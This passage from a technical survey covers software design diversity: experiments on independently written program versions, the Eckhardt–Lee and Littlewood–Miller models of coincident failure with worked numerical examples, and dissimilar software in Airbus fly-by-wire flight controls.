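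Knight and Leveson's launch problem contains many OR operations, and Bishop estimates that masking could produce dependency factors of ten to a hundred there. He suggests the problem may have been something of a worst case. Masking can't be the whole explanation, though, because the NASA program mostly does arithmetic, which leaves little room for masking, and its versions still failed together.

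### Thousands of programs from an online judge

None of these experiments had more than a few dozen versions. Van der Meulen found a much larger supply of versions in the UVa Online Judge, a programming website run by Miguel Revilla at the University of Valladolid in Spain. Users submit programs for set problems and learn whether each program is correct, but not which inputs it got wrong. By May 2004 the site had received about 2.5 million submissions for some 1,500 problems.

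Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision*, ran users' first submissions for three problems on thousands of inputs. In one problem, a sequence starts with a whole number, and each step halves the number if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until the result is 1. The program must find the longest such sequence for starting numbers between two limits. The researchers then removed the least reliable programs step by step, to imitate better testing, and calculated at each stage how much better a pair was than a single program.

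Programs that failed on more than about 3% of demands failed almost independently. As failure rates fell below about 1%, programs failed together increasingly more often than independence predicts, and the gain in reliability from pairing levelled off at a factor of between 10 and 100. Beyond that point, cutting each version's failure rate tenfold cuts the pair's about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if failures were independent.

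Van der Meulen's thesis suggests that this is because unreliable programs fail in many different ways, and removing them leaves a pool with fewer kinds of failure. The 8,069 wrong first submissions for the sequence problem produced 1,012 different patterns of output, but only a few were common.

Using different languages helped a little. Pairs that combined Pascal with C or C++ did at least as well as the others, partly because Pascal programmers rarely made mistakes in loops that step from one number to another, while C and C++ programmers often did. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (2008), van der Meulen and Revilla extended the analysis to 89,402 programs for 60 problems and found that the benefit of different languages was small. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* reports that some combinations of deliberate differences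 between versions worked much better than leaving diversity to chance, but the gains varied so much between problems that "the more diversity the better" does not hold as a rule.

The online judge provides more programs than any laboratory could afford to commission, but with little experimental control. The programs are small, most of the programmers were probably students, and some may have copied correct answers from each other. Van der Meulen and Revilla therefore rely on the trends rather than the absolute failure rates.

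### Changing the input

Identical copies of a program share its faults, but they can still help if they receive slightly different inputs, an approach called data diversity. Paul Ammann and Knight tested it in 1988 on the launch programs. When a program failed, they ran it again with a slightly changed input. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. If a program fails only when three points lie exactly in line, for example, moving one of them slightly may be enough, but a fault that affects a wide range of inputs will still cause a failure after a small change. The method also requires a change that does not alter the right answer.

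Two running copies of the same software can differ in internal state without anyone planning it. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two such copies on loosely connected machines. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study in which this arrangement tolerated 82% of the failures caused by software. Many of those failures occurred only in a particular internal state that the two machines did not share.

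### Testing versions against each other

Back-to-back testing, which checks only the inputs on which the versions' outputs differ, found 31 of 33 faults in a repeat of PODS. One of the two it missed was a computation error within the permitted tolerance, and the other may not have been a fault.

Back-to-back testing did less well in two other experiments than in PODS. It found 18 of 27 faults in the launch programs and 123 of 270 in the other experiment, although more laborious methods did no better in either. Bishop attributes part of the difference to procedure. The PODS researchers examined all three programs whenever any two disagreed and tested them again after each repair. The other two experiments counted a fault as found only if the vote identified it correctly, so they missed a fault whenever two wrong versions outvoted a correct one.

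Back-to-back testing improves each version, but comparing versions cannot reveal the mistakes they share, so the faults that remain are more likely to be shared. Shimeall and Leveson's study suggests that other kinds of testing tend to miss shared faults too. In the UCLA–Honeywell experiment, identical faults made up a much larger share of the faults that testing found after acceptance than of those removed before it. This fits that pattern, but testing found only five faults after acceptance, too few to prove much.

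### Several versions or one good one

A second version doubles the cost of coding but not of everything else. The requirements need to be written only once, but more carefully, because any ambiguity can make correct versions disagree. Back-to-back testing saves some effort, while voting and coordinating the teams take more. In Anderson's experiment, the second version did not have to do everything the first one did.

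The alternative is to spend the extra money on a single version. Littlewood and colleagues point out that this brings diminishing returns, because testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years. Removing one of those costs as much as removing any other fault but barely improves reliability.

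Les Hatton made an argument of this kind for diversity in 1997. He accepted that versions do not fail independently, but argued that three versions of ordinary quality would still be more reliable than one "state-of-the-art" version made with the same effort. On Knight and Leveson's data, the single version would have to be 19 times more reliable than an ordinary one to match the average triple. Hatton also expected the advantage of diversity to grow as the reliability target rose, which requires the gain from voting to increase as versions get better.

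Bishop's calculation with fault-free programs gives this some support. A triple has about a third of the risk of a single version if nine versions in ten are fault-free, and about a thirtieth if 99 in 100 are. But this assumes that the chance of a fault-free program is the same in both cases, and the builders of a single version could have spent the money saved on improving it.

Bev Littlewood, Peter Popov and Lorenzo Strigini disputed Hatton's extrapolation in 2000. Knight and Leveson's data gave Hatton some support once the worst programs were removed, but in the NASA data the gain from diversity was smallest where single versions failed least. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also cited a simulation in which versions became more dependent as they became more reliable. Their preliminary modelling showed that dependence could rise or fall, and they concluded that nobody could tell in advance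 which would happen.

They admit that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. The NASA figures come from the same 20 programs in easier and harder situations, so they do not show what happens when a better process produces better programs. The online-judge data come closer to showing this, and the gain stopped growing in those data. This makes Hatton's extrapolation unsafe, but his basic claim could still hold for many projects, since even a constant tenfold gain may be cheaper than making one program ten times better.

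Van der Meulen also measured a cheaper option, adding run-time checks that reject implausible results. The checks reduced failures, but by much less than a second version did, and less consistently, because it was largely luck whether a check matched the programmers' mistakes.

Littlewood and colleagues offer another reason to pay for diversity. Software quality varies a great deal between teams, so a second version insures the buyer against an unusually bad first one.

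| What the experiments agree on | What none of them can show |
|---|---|
| Several versions fail less often than one, on average. | How large the gain would be in a new industrial project. |
| The gain varies widely, and some combinations gain almost nothing. | Which versions will work well together before anyone has tested them. |
| Fairly reliable versions can still share failures, even when their faults are unrelated. | Whether the same money would have achieved more if spent on a single version. |

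## Why independently written versions fail together: the Eckhardt–Lee model

Two versions can fail on the same input even when their programmers have never spoken and their faults have nothing in common. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA's Langley Research Center explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, published in January 1985, a year before Knight and Leveson's results appeared in a journal. They proved that versions written in complete isolation will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard to get right.

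They illustrated the idea with two coins. Under one set of conditions each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Someone picks the conditions at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the results were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. It is higher because both coins are tossed under the same conditions, even though neither coin affects the other.

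An earlier model accounted for shared errors by adding a single correlation factor to the independence formula. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one number was enough, because the chance of a shared error probably varies from input to input. They instead used a function with a value for each input.

### Programs and demands as random draws

The model treats both the demand and the program as random. The demand is drawn from the demand profile. The program is drawn from the population of all programs that a team might write from a given specification. Some of these programs are correct, the others contain various faults, and each has some probability of being the one that a team produces. Commissioning versions from two separate teams amounts to two independent draws from this population.

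Nobody could list the population, but hardware engineers reason in a similar way. Eckhardt and Lee point out that the predicted reliability of one device is usually based on tests of other devices of the same type.

The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from the population fails on demand x. If 100 teams wrote the program and 30 of their programs failed on x, θ(x) would be about 0.3. Eckhardt and Lee called θ the "intensity of coincident errors". The later name "difficulty" can mislead, because a demand is difficult in this sense if many programs fail on it, even if the programmers thought that part of the job was easy. For example, more than one of Knight and Leveson's students forgot the 180-degree case, where three radar points lie in a straight line, though it involves no advanced geometry.

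The values of θ also depend on how the teams work. Their training, languages and testing affect which programs they are likely to write, so teams that use different methods can have different difficulty functions.

### Independent on each demand, dependent overall

Take two versions, A and B, from separate teams, and fix one demand x. Version A fails on it with probability θ(x), and so does version B. Since the two draws are independent,

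P(A and B fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

Once the demand x is known, B fails with probability θ(x) whether or not A fails. This is called conditional independence.

In use, nobody knows which demand will come next, so the probabilities have to be averaged over the demand profile. Write Q(x) for the probability of demand x and E for an average weighted by these probabilities. Then

P(A fails) = sum of Q(x) × θ(x) = E[θ]

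P(A and B fail) = sum of Q(x) × θ(x)² = E[θ²]

The variance of θ, a measure of how widely it varies between demands, is by definition Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging this gives the main result:

P(A and B fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two failure probabilities gives E[θ]². The model adds the variance of θ, which is never negative and is zero only if θ has the same value on every demand that can occur. Unconditional independence therefore requires all demands to be equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. If no program fails on most inputs and a small percentage of programs fail on the rest, θ already varies. Anyone who multiplies the failure probabilities is assuming a constant θ, usually without realizing it.

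Failures are not independent when θ varies between demands, even if its average is low. Suppose θ is 0.001 on every demand. One version fails once in a thousand demands, and two versions fail together once in a million. If θ is instead 1 on one demand in a thousand and 0 on the rest, one version still fails once in a thousand demands, but two versions fail together just as often, because every version fails on the same demands.

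Dividing the main result by P(A fails) gives the chance that B fails on a random demand once A has failed on it:

P(B fails, given that A fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

Learning that A failed on a demand raises the probability that B will fail on it too, because A's failure is evidence that the demand is difficult. Similarly, if one candidate gets a randomly chosen exam question wrong, we suspect that the question was hard and expect other candidates to do badly on it too, even if they sat the exam in another town.

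### A worked example with five demands

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model in their 2001 review with an example in which teams can write only four programs, P1 to P4, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and only five demands exist.

| Demand | Probability of the demand | Programs that fail on it | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.99 | none | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.001 | P1 | 0.1 |
| x₃ | 0.004 | P2, P3 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 |
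| x₄ | 0.0045 | P1, P2, P3 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| x₅ | 0.0005 | P4 | 0.3 |

A single version fails with probability

E[θ] = 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0045 × 0.7 + 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0058

For a pair in which either version is enough, θ is squared:

E[θ²] = 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 0.36 + 0.0045 × 0.49 + 0.0005 × 0.09 = 0.0037

Multiplying the two versions' failure probabilities would give 0.0058² = 0.000034, which is 110 times too low. Nearly all of the 0.0037 comes from the variance. Adding the second version reduces the failure probability by only about a third.

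Demands x₃ and x₄ make up less than 1% of all demands but cause 96% of a single version's failures. So if one version has failed, the demand was almost certainly x₃ or x₄, on which most programs fail. The chance that the second version fails too is 0.0037 / 0.0058, or 64%, compared with 0.58% on a randomly chosen demand.

A failure is also evidence about the program. Littlewood and Miller showed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) that programs and demands play symmetric roles in the model, so the argument also holds with the two exchanged. In the example, P2 and P3 have a pfd of 0.0085, P1 has 0.0055 and P4 has 0.0005. A program that has failed once is probably one of the worse ones, so its probability of failing on the next random demand is 0.0080 instead of 0.0058.

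### When voting makes things worse

The example turns out differently if the system takes a majority vote. On a demand with difficulty θ, at least two of three versions fail with probability θ²(3 − 2θ), the same expression as for three independent versions, because the versions do fail independently once the demand is fixed. Averaged over the five demands, this comes to

0.001 × 0.028 + 0.004 × 0.648 + 0.0045 × 0.784 + 0.0005 × 0.216 = 0.0063

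A 2-out-of-3 system is therefore slightly less reliable than a single version, which fails with probability 0.0058. If the three versions failed independently, the system would fail with probability 0.0001.

Voting makes the more common outcome on each demand more likely. A vote among three programs fails only 22% of the time on x₅, where 30% of programs fail, but 78% of the time on x₄, where 70% fail and the correct programs are usually in the minority. As the number of versions increases, the vote becomes almost always right on demands where θ is below one half and almost always wrong where it is above. Here θ is above one half on x₃ and x₄, which have a combined probability of 0.004 + 0.0045 = 0.0085.

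| Versions | Majority vote | 1-out-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |
| 3 | 0.0063 | 0.0024 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0011 |
| very many | 0.0085 | approaches 0 |

A 1-out-of-N system works if any of its N versions works, so wrong versions cannot outvote a right one, and adding a version never makes the system less reliable. The probability that all N versions fail is E[θᴺ]. In the example, each extra version reduces this probability by only 30 to 36%, because about 70% of programs fail on the hardest demand. If versions failed independently, each extra version would divide it by 172.

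If versions failed independently, majority voting would help whenever the average version failed less than half the time. This is not enough when θ varies, as in the example, where the average version fails on well under 1% of demands but voting still does worse than a single version. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting never does worse, on average, than a single version if θ is at most one half on every demand. θ can also exceed one half on some demands, provided that demands equally far below one half are at least as probable. The example does not meet this condition, since demands with θ = 0.7 have a probability of 0.0045 and those with θ = 0.3 only 0.0005.

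In other cases, reliability peaks at a certain number of versions. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure probability falls until the system has seven versions and then rises. Extra versions at first mask failures on the easier demands, but once few of those failures remain, further versions mainly make a wrong majority on the hard demands more likely. Even then, the system remains more reliable than a single version.

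Values of θ above one half are extreme, and Eckhardt and Lee called one such case "perhaps highly unlikely". They had almost no data on θ, so they also tried a milder pattern they thought reasonable. In it, 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than one program in ten to fail. The average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five versions with a majority vote then fail about 100 times less often than one version, whereas the independence formula predicts more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs takes 17 versions, while the independence formula gives five.

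A very reliable population can have the same problem. In another of their examples, 5% of programs fail on each of a small set of inputs, one in every 100,000, and no program fails on any other input. The average version therefore fails once in two million inputs. Reaching one failure in a billion takes nine versions, whereas three would be enough if the versions failed independently.

### The formula applied to the 1986 data

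The 27 versions that Knight and Leveson tested give an estimate of how large the variance term can be in practice.

The rate at which the average pair failed together, 1.30 × 10⁻⁵, is an estimate of E[θ²]. For the same pairs, the product of the two versions' separate failure rates averages 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is an estimate of E[θ]². The difference between them, about 1.26 × 10⁻⁵, is the variance term. It is about 35 times as large as the independence term. (Squaring the average version's failure rate gives 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ instead, and a variance term 25 times as large. That calculation in effect pairs each version with itself one time in 27, which inflates the result because version 22 was so much worse than the others.)

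The counts also show roughly how θ was distributed. No version failed on 98.4% of the tests, and exactly one failed on 1.5%. On the two worst tests, eight of the 27 versions failed, which suggests a θ of about 0.3. So θ varied a great deal, with a standard deviation about five times its average, but it stayed well below 0.5, the level above which most programs fail. According to the model, this is why voting helped in the experiment.

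### How far the assumptions hold

The model optimistically assumes that versions are drawn independently from the population, so the teams must share nothing that affects their mistakes beyond the problem and the general way of working that θ already reflects. Real teams share more than this. When one of them finds a flaw in the specification, the managers may send a correction to all of them. Suppose the correction has an even chance of being misleading about one demand, and that a fifth of teams fail on that demand if it is misleading and none do otherwise. Then θ is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the model gives a probability of 0.1² = 0.01 that two versions both fail. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, because both teams received the same correction. Salako (2012), in *Extension to models of coincident failure in multiversion software*, generalized the model to cover such shared influences.

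Testing can also make failures in different versions dependent. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, point out that two versions debugged as a pair are no longer independent draws from the population. Suppose half of all programs fail on some demand before testing, and a random set of tests has a 50% chance of exposing the problem, which the programmers then fix. After testing, a quarter of programs still fail on the demand. If each version gets its own set of tests, both fail with probability 0.25² = 0.0625. If they share one set, both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125, because tests that miss the problem in one version miss it in the other. They add that testing could also make all demands about equally difficult, which would bring failures closer to independence, but they consider it unclear how realistic this is.

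Both examples make coincident failures more common than in the basic model. This strengthens Eckhardt and Lee's case against multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, since they found dependence even under conditions more favourable than real projects can achieve.

The model does not cover mistakes in the specification. It treats a version as correct if it does what the specification requires, so if the specification is wrong about a demand, versions that follow it all do the wrong thing without raising θ. To include such mistakes, we can judge the versions by what the system actually needs to do. If every team follows the specification, θ is then 1 on the affected demands, and no number of versions can bring the failure probability below the probability of those demands. Ambiguous passages raise θ without taking it to 1, because some teams read them correctly. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus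 (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found that the shared failures of 48 AI-written programs were concentrated in a few hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

The most serious practical obstacle is that nobody knows θ for a new project. Estimating it for even one demand requires running many separately written programs on that demand. Even 27 versions give an imprecise estimate. If one team in ten would get a demand wrong, there is still a 6% chance that all 27 versions get it right. Two or three versions give almost no information. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the variance term cannot be estimated for a new development, although it can be in experiments that produce many versions. For a new system, the model therefore gives the direction of the error from assuming independence but not its size.

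Even if we knew θ, it would give only averages over all the systems that might have been built. In the five-demand example, the average pair has a pfd of 0.0037, but no actual pair has that value. In 42% of pairs, P4 is combined with one of the other three programs, and the two versions never fail together. In 36%, both versions are P2 or P3, which fail on exactly the same demands, and the pair has a pfd of 0.0085, which is worse than that of the average single version. A pair that never fails together does not disprove the model. Eckhardt and Lee compare it to a coin that lands heads twice in two tosses, which does not prove that the coin is biased.

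The model gives only the average failure probability over possible pairs of programs. Someone who has bought two finished programs cannot tell from that average whether their pair is one of the good ones. A safety assessor needs the probability that a particular system is worse than some limit, which depends on the whole spread of possible pairs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, name the restriction to averages as one of the model's two main limitations, along with its unknown parameters.

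## Forcing versions to differ: the Littlewood–Miller model

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams work in the same way, so a single difficulty function θ(x) describes them both. Project managers often try to make teams work differently by imposing different programming languages, algorithms or test methods, which engineers call forced diversity. In 1989 Bev Littlewood of City University in London and Douglas Miller of George Mason University in Virginia extended the model to cover forced diversity. Their paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, shows that versions written by different methods can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

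### Two difficulty functions

In this model, a method is the whole set of constraints a team works under. Teams that follow different methods tend to write different programs, so each method has its own difficulty function. The function θA(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn program written by method A fails on demand x, and θB(x) is the same probability for method B.

Take one version from each method. If the teams work in isolation, the two versions still fail independently on any fixed demand, so both fail on x with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over the demand profile gives

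P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The product E[θA] × E[θB] is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The covariance, Cov(θA, θB), is the average of (θA − E[θA]) × (θB − E[θB]). It is positive if the demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When both teams use the same method, θA and θB are identical, so the covariance becomes the variance of θ, which can't be negative, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

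Suppose that demands fall into two equally likely classes, and that each method has trouble with only one of them.

| Demand class | Probability | θA | θB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 |

A version from either method fails with probability 0.01, so if failures were independent, a pair would fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A pair with one version from each method (AB) never fails together, because no demand is hard for both methods. The covariance is −0.0001, which cancels the 0.0001 expected under independence. A pair with both versions from method A (AA) fails together with probability 0.5 × 0.02² = 0.0002, twice the probability under independence.

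The average AB pair has a pfd of zero if, on every demand that can occur, at least one of the methods never produces a program that fails. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that both versions may well be faulty even then.

### Why nobody can count on negative covariance

If an assessor knew that the covariance was negative, multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would give a conservative claim. Two versions, each with a pfd of 0.001, would then support a claim of one failure in a million demands, as the early advocates of N-version programming had hoped. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Like the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the covariance can be estimated only from many programs per method, and a real project has just one program for each.

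Littlewood and Miller estimated the covariance from two experiments. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's 1986 versions and negative in a study by Knight and Ammann, in which the experimenters planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case "rather a contrived one". It shows that negative covariance can occur, but finding it took 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the other.

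Particular pairs of versions can be negatively correlated too. Salako reports that among Knight and Leveson's 27 versions the only such pairs were those that never failed together at all. For two finished versions the covariance equals

P(both fail) × P(both succeed) − P(only A fails) × P(only B fails)

The covariance between two versions' failures is positive when they fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities, which is very small for reliable versions. If each version fails 100 times in a million tests, the expected number of shared failures under independence is 0.01, so a single shared failure would make the estimated covariance positive.

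Testing a finished pair does not solve the problem. To show with 95% confidence that two versions, each with a pfd of 0.001, fail together less often than independence predicts, a tester needs about three million demands without a shared failure. The same test would directly demonstrate a pfd of one in a million for the pair, so the independence assumption would no longer be needed.

### When mixing methods is the better bet

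Even without an estimate of the covariance, the model can sometimes say which of two designs to prefer. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, θA × θB is never more than half of θA² + θB². Averaging over demands gives

P(AB fails) ≤ ½ × [P(AA fails) + P(BB fails)]

The average failure probability of AA and BB exceeds that of AB by half the average of (θA − θB)², so mixing methods helps more when their difficulties differ more. If AA and BB are equally reliable, AB is more reliable than either, unless each demand is equally hard under both methods, in which case all three are equally reliable. For a manager who does not know which method is better, choosing AB is on average at least as good as tossing a coin between AA and BB.

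The condition concerns the reliability of pairs, so it is not enough for single versions to be equally reliable, although Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review suggests that it is. Suppose there are two equally likely classes of demand. θA is 0.005 on class 1 and 0.015 on class 2, while θB is 0 on class 1 and 0.02 on class 2. Versions from either method have a pfd of 0.01. But AA fails with probability 0.000125, AB with 0.00015 and BB with 0.0002, so the mixed pair is worse than AA. Versions from both methods are more likely to fail on class 2, and θB varies more between the classes than θA does. Salako gives a simpler case where mixing doesn't help. If A is at least as good as B on every demand, AA is at least as good as AB.

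Salako and Strigini proved that the result for equally good pairs still holds without strict isolation, when the teams share influences such as the same corrections to the specification. They also question whether isolation is always ideal. A shared influence that helps or hinders both teams at once, such as a client who moves the delivery date, makes coincident failures more likely. An influence that helps one team on the demands where it hinders the other would make such failures less likely. For example, a manager could let both teams choose their algorithms freely as long as the choices differ.

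### Spreading methods evenly

Littlewood and Miller also considered systems with more channels than methods. If a 1-out-of-5 system needs five versions but only three methods (A, B and C) are available, the best design uses all three as evenly as possible, so AABBC is better than AAABC.

The argument is the same as for pairs. AABBC fails with probability E[θA² × θB² × θC], and AAABC with probability E[θA³ × θB × θC]. If AAABC and ABBBC are equally reliable, each fails with a probability equal to their average:

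½ × E[θA × θB × θC × (θA² + θB²)]

Replacing θA² + θB² by 2 × θA × θB can only make this smaller, and the result is the failure probability of AABBC.

Suppose demands fall into three equally likely classes, and each method has a difficulty of 0.1 on a different class and 0.01 on the other two. A single version then has a pfd of 0.04.

| 1-out-of-5 system | Failures per billion demands |
|---|---|
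| AABBC | 7 |
| AAABC | 34 |
| AAAAA | 3,333 |
| Five versions, if independent | 102 |

The theorem assumes that the methods are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels leaves the reliability of every mixture unchanged. If A were better than B and C on every demand, the best system would be AAAAA. Salako proved a related result under a weaker assumption. If a manager has N channels and N methods, and no reason to prefer any assignment of methods to channels, then using each method once gives a system that fails no more often than the average of all the assignments that repeat a method.

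### When diversity hurts a majority vote

These theorems apply to systems that work if any one channel works. But Littlewood and colleagues note that a majority-vote (2-out-of-3) system built with three methods can be worse than one built with a single method, which can in turn be worse than a single version. For an example of both effects, suppose three sets of demands each have probability q, and each method has trouble with a different two of them.

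| Demand set | Probability | θA | θB | θC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | q | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | q | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A single version from any method fails with probability 2q × 0.9 = 1.8q. Three versions from method A can fail only on sets 1 and 2, where the majority vote is wrong with probability 0.9² × (3 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.972, so the system fails with probability 2q × 0.972 ≈ 1.94q. With one version from each method, every set has two versions that each fail with probability 0.9 and one that is always right. The vote is wrong when both of the fallible versions fail, which has probability 0.9² = 0.81. This is true of all three sets, so the diverse system fails with probability 3q × 0.81 = 2.43q.

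Mixing the methods has spread failures over more demands without reducing them enough on any of them. In a 1-out-of-3 system, the version that is always right would be enough, so the diverse system would never fail.

The example depends on very high difficulties. If each 0.9 were 0.1, a single version would fail with probability 0.2q, the one-method vote with 0.056q and the diverse vote with 0.03q. In general, write m for the mean of the three difficulties on a demand. On that demand, the failure probability of the mixed vote is lower than the average for the three one-method votes by

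½ × [(θA − θB)² + (θA − θC)² + (θB − θC)²] × (1 − 2m)

Mixing therefore helps wherever m is below one half and hurts wherever it is above. In the example m is 0.6.

Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for 2-out-of-3 systems without constraints that nobody can verify in practice, and this condition on m is one of them. It plausibly holds for most demands, since even the worst inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment made only eight of the 27 versions fail. But a mistake in the specification can push all three difficulties close to 1, and no project can check every demand.

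### Diversity against quality

A method B whose weak spots differ from A's may be so much worse than A that an AB pair fails more often than an AA pair. In the earlier example of two equally likely classes, θA is 0.02 on class 1 and 0 on class 2. If θB is 0.03 on class 1 and 0.05 on class 2, the covariance of θA and θB is negative, at −0.0001. Yet AB fails with probability 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0003, compared with 0.0002 for AA, because B is worse than A even on class 1, its easier class.

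The opposite can happen too. Suppose method A has a difficulty of 0.01 on both classes, so that AA fails with probability 0.0001. Method C has a difficulty of 0.03 on class 1 and 0 on class 2, and method D the reverse. Versions from C or D fail 1.5 times as often as versions from A, and pairing either with an A version gives a failure probability of 0.00015. But the pair CD never fails, so the best system combines the two least reliable methods. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, accept that such cases exist in theory but think people are unlikely to recognize one in practice.

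### Which differences help

Littlewood and Strigini wrote their report for the British nuclear industry, whose engineers wanted to know which ways of forcing diversity to choose. They found no statistical evidence for ranking the methods. There are too many possible combinations to test. An expensive experiment could show how well one choice worked on one problem, but the effect might differ for another product or company. Knowing how two languages differ and how two test methods differ is not enough either, because they combine into four possible processes, whose differences may not simply add up.

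Engineers' knowledge is mostly about the mistakes people make, but as Littlewood and colleagues point out, system reliability depends on how often the resulting faults cause failures. A rule that prevents the two teams from sharing a hundred faults does little for reliability if those faults would rarely have caused failures.

The experimental evidence is limited but fits this caution. Among the contest programs that van der Meulen and Revilla analysed, the benefit of using different programming languages depended on the problem. Salako notes that very reliable programs gained significantly from language diversity on one problem, while on another shared failures still undermined the benefit. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure* (2026) reports that mixing AI models helps only partially.

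Littlewood and Strigini's advice follows from this ignorance. They put separate development first, because human error is partly random and separation makes use of that randomness whatever the methods are. A project should then adopt every further difference that is cheap, plausible and free of obvious side effects. For the expensive ones, they distinguish three kinds of threat: mistakes in the structure or algorithms, mistakes in coding, and defects in the platform, such as the compiler, processor or operating system. High-level differences tend to produce low-level ones, but not the reverse. Two programs built on different algorithms will probably also have different code, which makes it less likely that one compiler bug affects both. Littlewood and Strigini therefore broadly favour differences in specification and algorithm over writing one version in C and the other in assembly language,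 although the high-level differences tend to cost more and are harder to apply correctly.

The same theory has been easier to apply to a related problem, choosing methods for finding faults in a single program. Here the difficulty of a fault is the probability that a given method misses it. Suppose that half of the faults concern logic and half concern timing. Testing misses 20% of the logic faults and 80% of the timing faults, while code inspection does the reverse. Each method alone misses half of all faults. Two rounds of testing miss 0.5 × (0.2² + 0.8²) = 34%, but one round of testing and one of inspection miss only 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, less than the 25% that independence would give. Littlewood and colleagues were able to estimate the quantities in the model from an experiment on a railway signalling application because one program contains many faults on which to compare the methods.

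### Functional diversity

In functional diversity, the channels not only run different code but also measure different physical quantities. One may shut a reactor down because of its temperature and the other because of its pressure. The two teams then solve different problems, which many engineers expect to work better than giving them the same problem. Some have argued that if a careful analysis finds no direct link between the channels, such as a shared software module, an assessor may treat their failures as independent.

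That argument comes from hardware. A pressure sensor and a temperature sensor are unlikely to break for the same physical reason, but two design teams can still make mistakes about the same events. Each event in the plant determines both the pressures and the temperatures, so each demand has a difficulty for each team, and the Littlewood–Miller formula still applies. An assessor who doesn't know the difficulties in detail can expect independence only if, for at least one team, every demand is equally difficult.

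Suppose that one demand in 100 occurs while the plant is starting up, when readings behave unusually. Each team's channel has a probability of 0.1 of mishandling such a demand and 0.001 of mishandling any other, so its overall probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 0.002. If the channels failed independently, the probability of both failing on the same demand would be about 0.000004. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0001, about 25 times higher, even though the channels share no sensors or code.

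Real channels may have more in common than these two. Littlewood and colleagues warn that channels taking different measurements can still contain equivalent building blocks, such as routines for standard mathematical functions. The same plant conditions could also overload the computers in both channels at once, so the hardware and operating systems may need to differ too. Littlewood and colleagues still regard functional diversity as an effective way to pursue high reliability, but they treat it as a kind of forced diversity, for which a claim of low dependence needs separate evidence.

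## Dissimilar software in aircraft flight control

Aviation engineers call deliberate differences between redundant units dissimilarity. Aircraft makers had to decide whether to pay for different programs without knowing how much they would gain. Airbus wrote several programs for its airliners' flight controls. Boeing planned to do the same for the 777 but ended up writing one program and running it on three kinds of processor.

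In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilots' controls and send electrical commands to the actuators that move the control surfaces, such as the elevators, which pitch the nose up and down. A software fault can cause disaster either by making the computers move a surface without a command, which engineers call a runaway, or by making all the computers stop working. Switching off a suspect computer prevents a runaway but brings the aircraft closer to having no working computers.

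### From the A310 to the A320

Airbus first used digital flight controls in the early 1980s on the A310. Two different programs calculated the movements of the slats and flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) explain in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* that a runaway of these surfaces had to be extremely improbable, but that the crew could cope with losing the use of them. Disconnection was therefore a safe state, like shutting off the burner in a boiler.

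On the A320, certified in early 1988, computers control all the surfaces, so disconnecting all the computers is not safe. The aircraft has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Any one of the five is enough to fly the aircraft safely.

Each computer has a control channel, which commands the actuators, and a monitor channel, which checks those commands. The channels have separate processors, memories, power supplies and programs. If their results differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over almost instantly. The system does not use majority voting. Bishop describes the arrangement as a diverse self-checking pair, with other pairs standing by.

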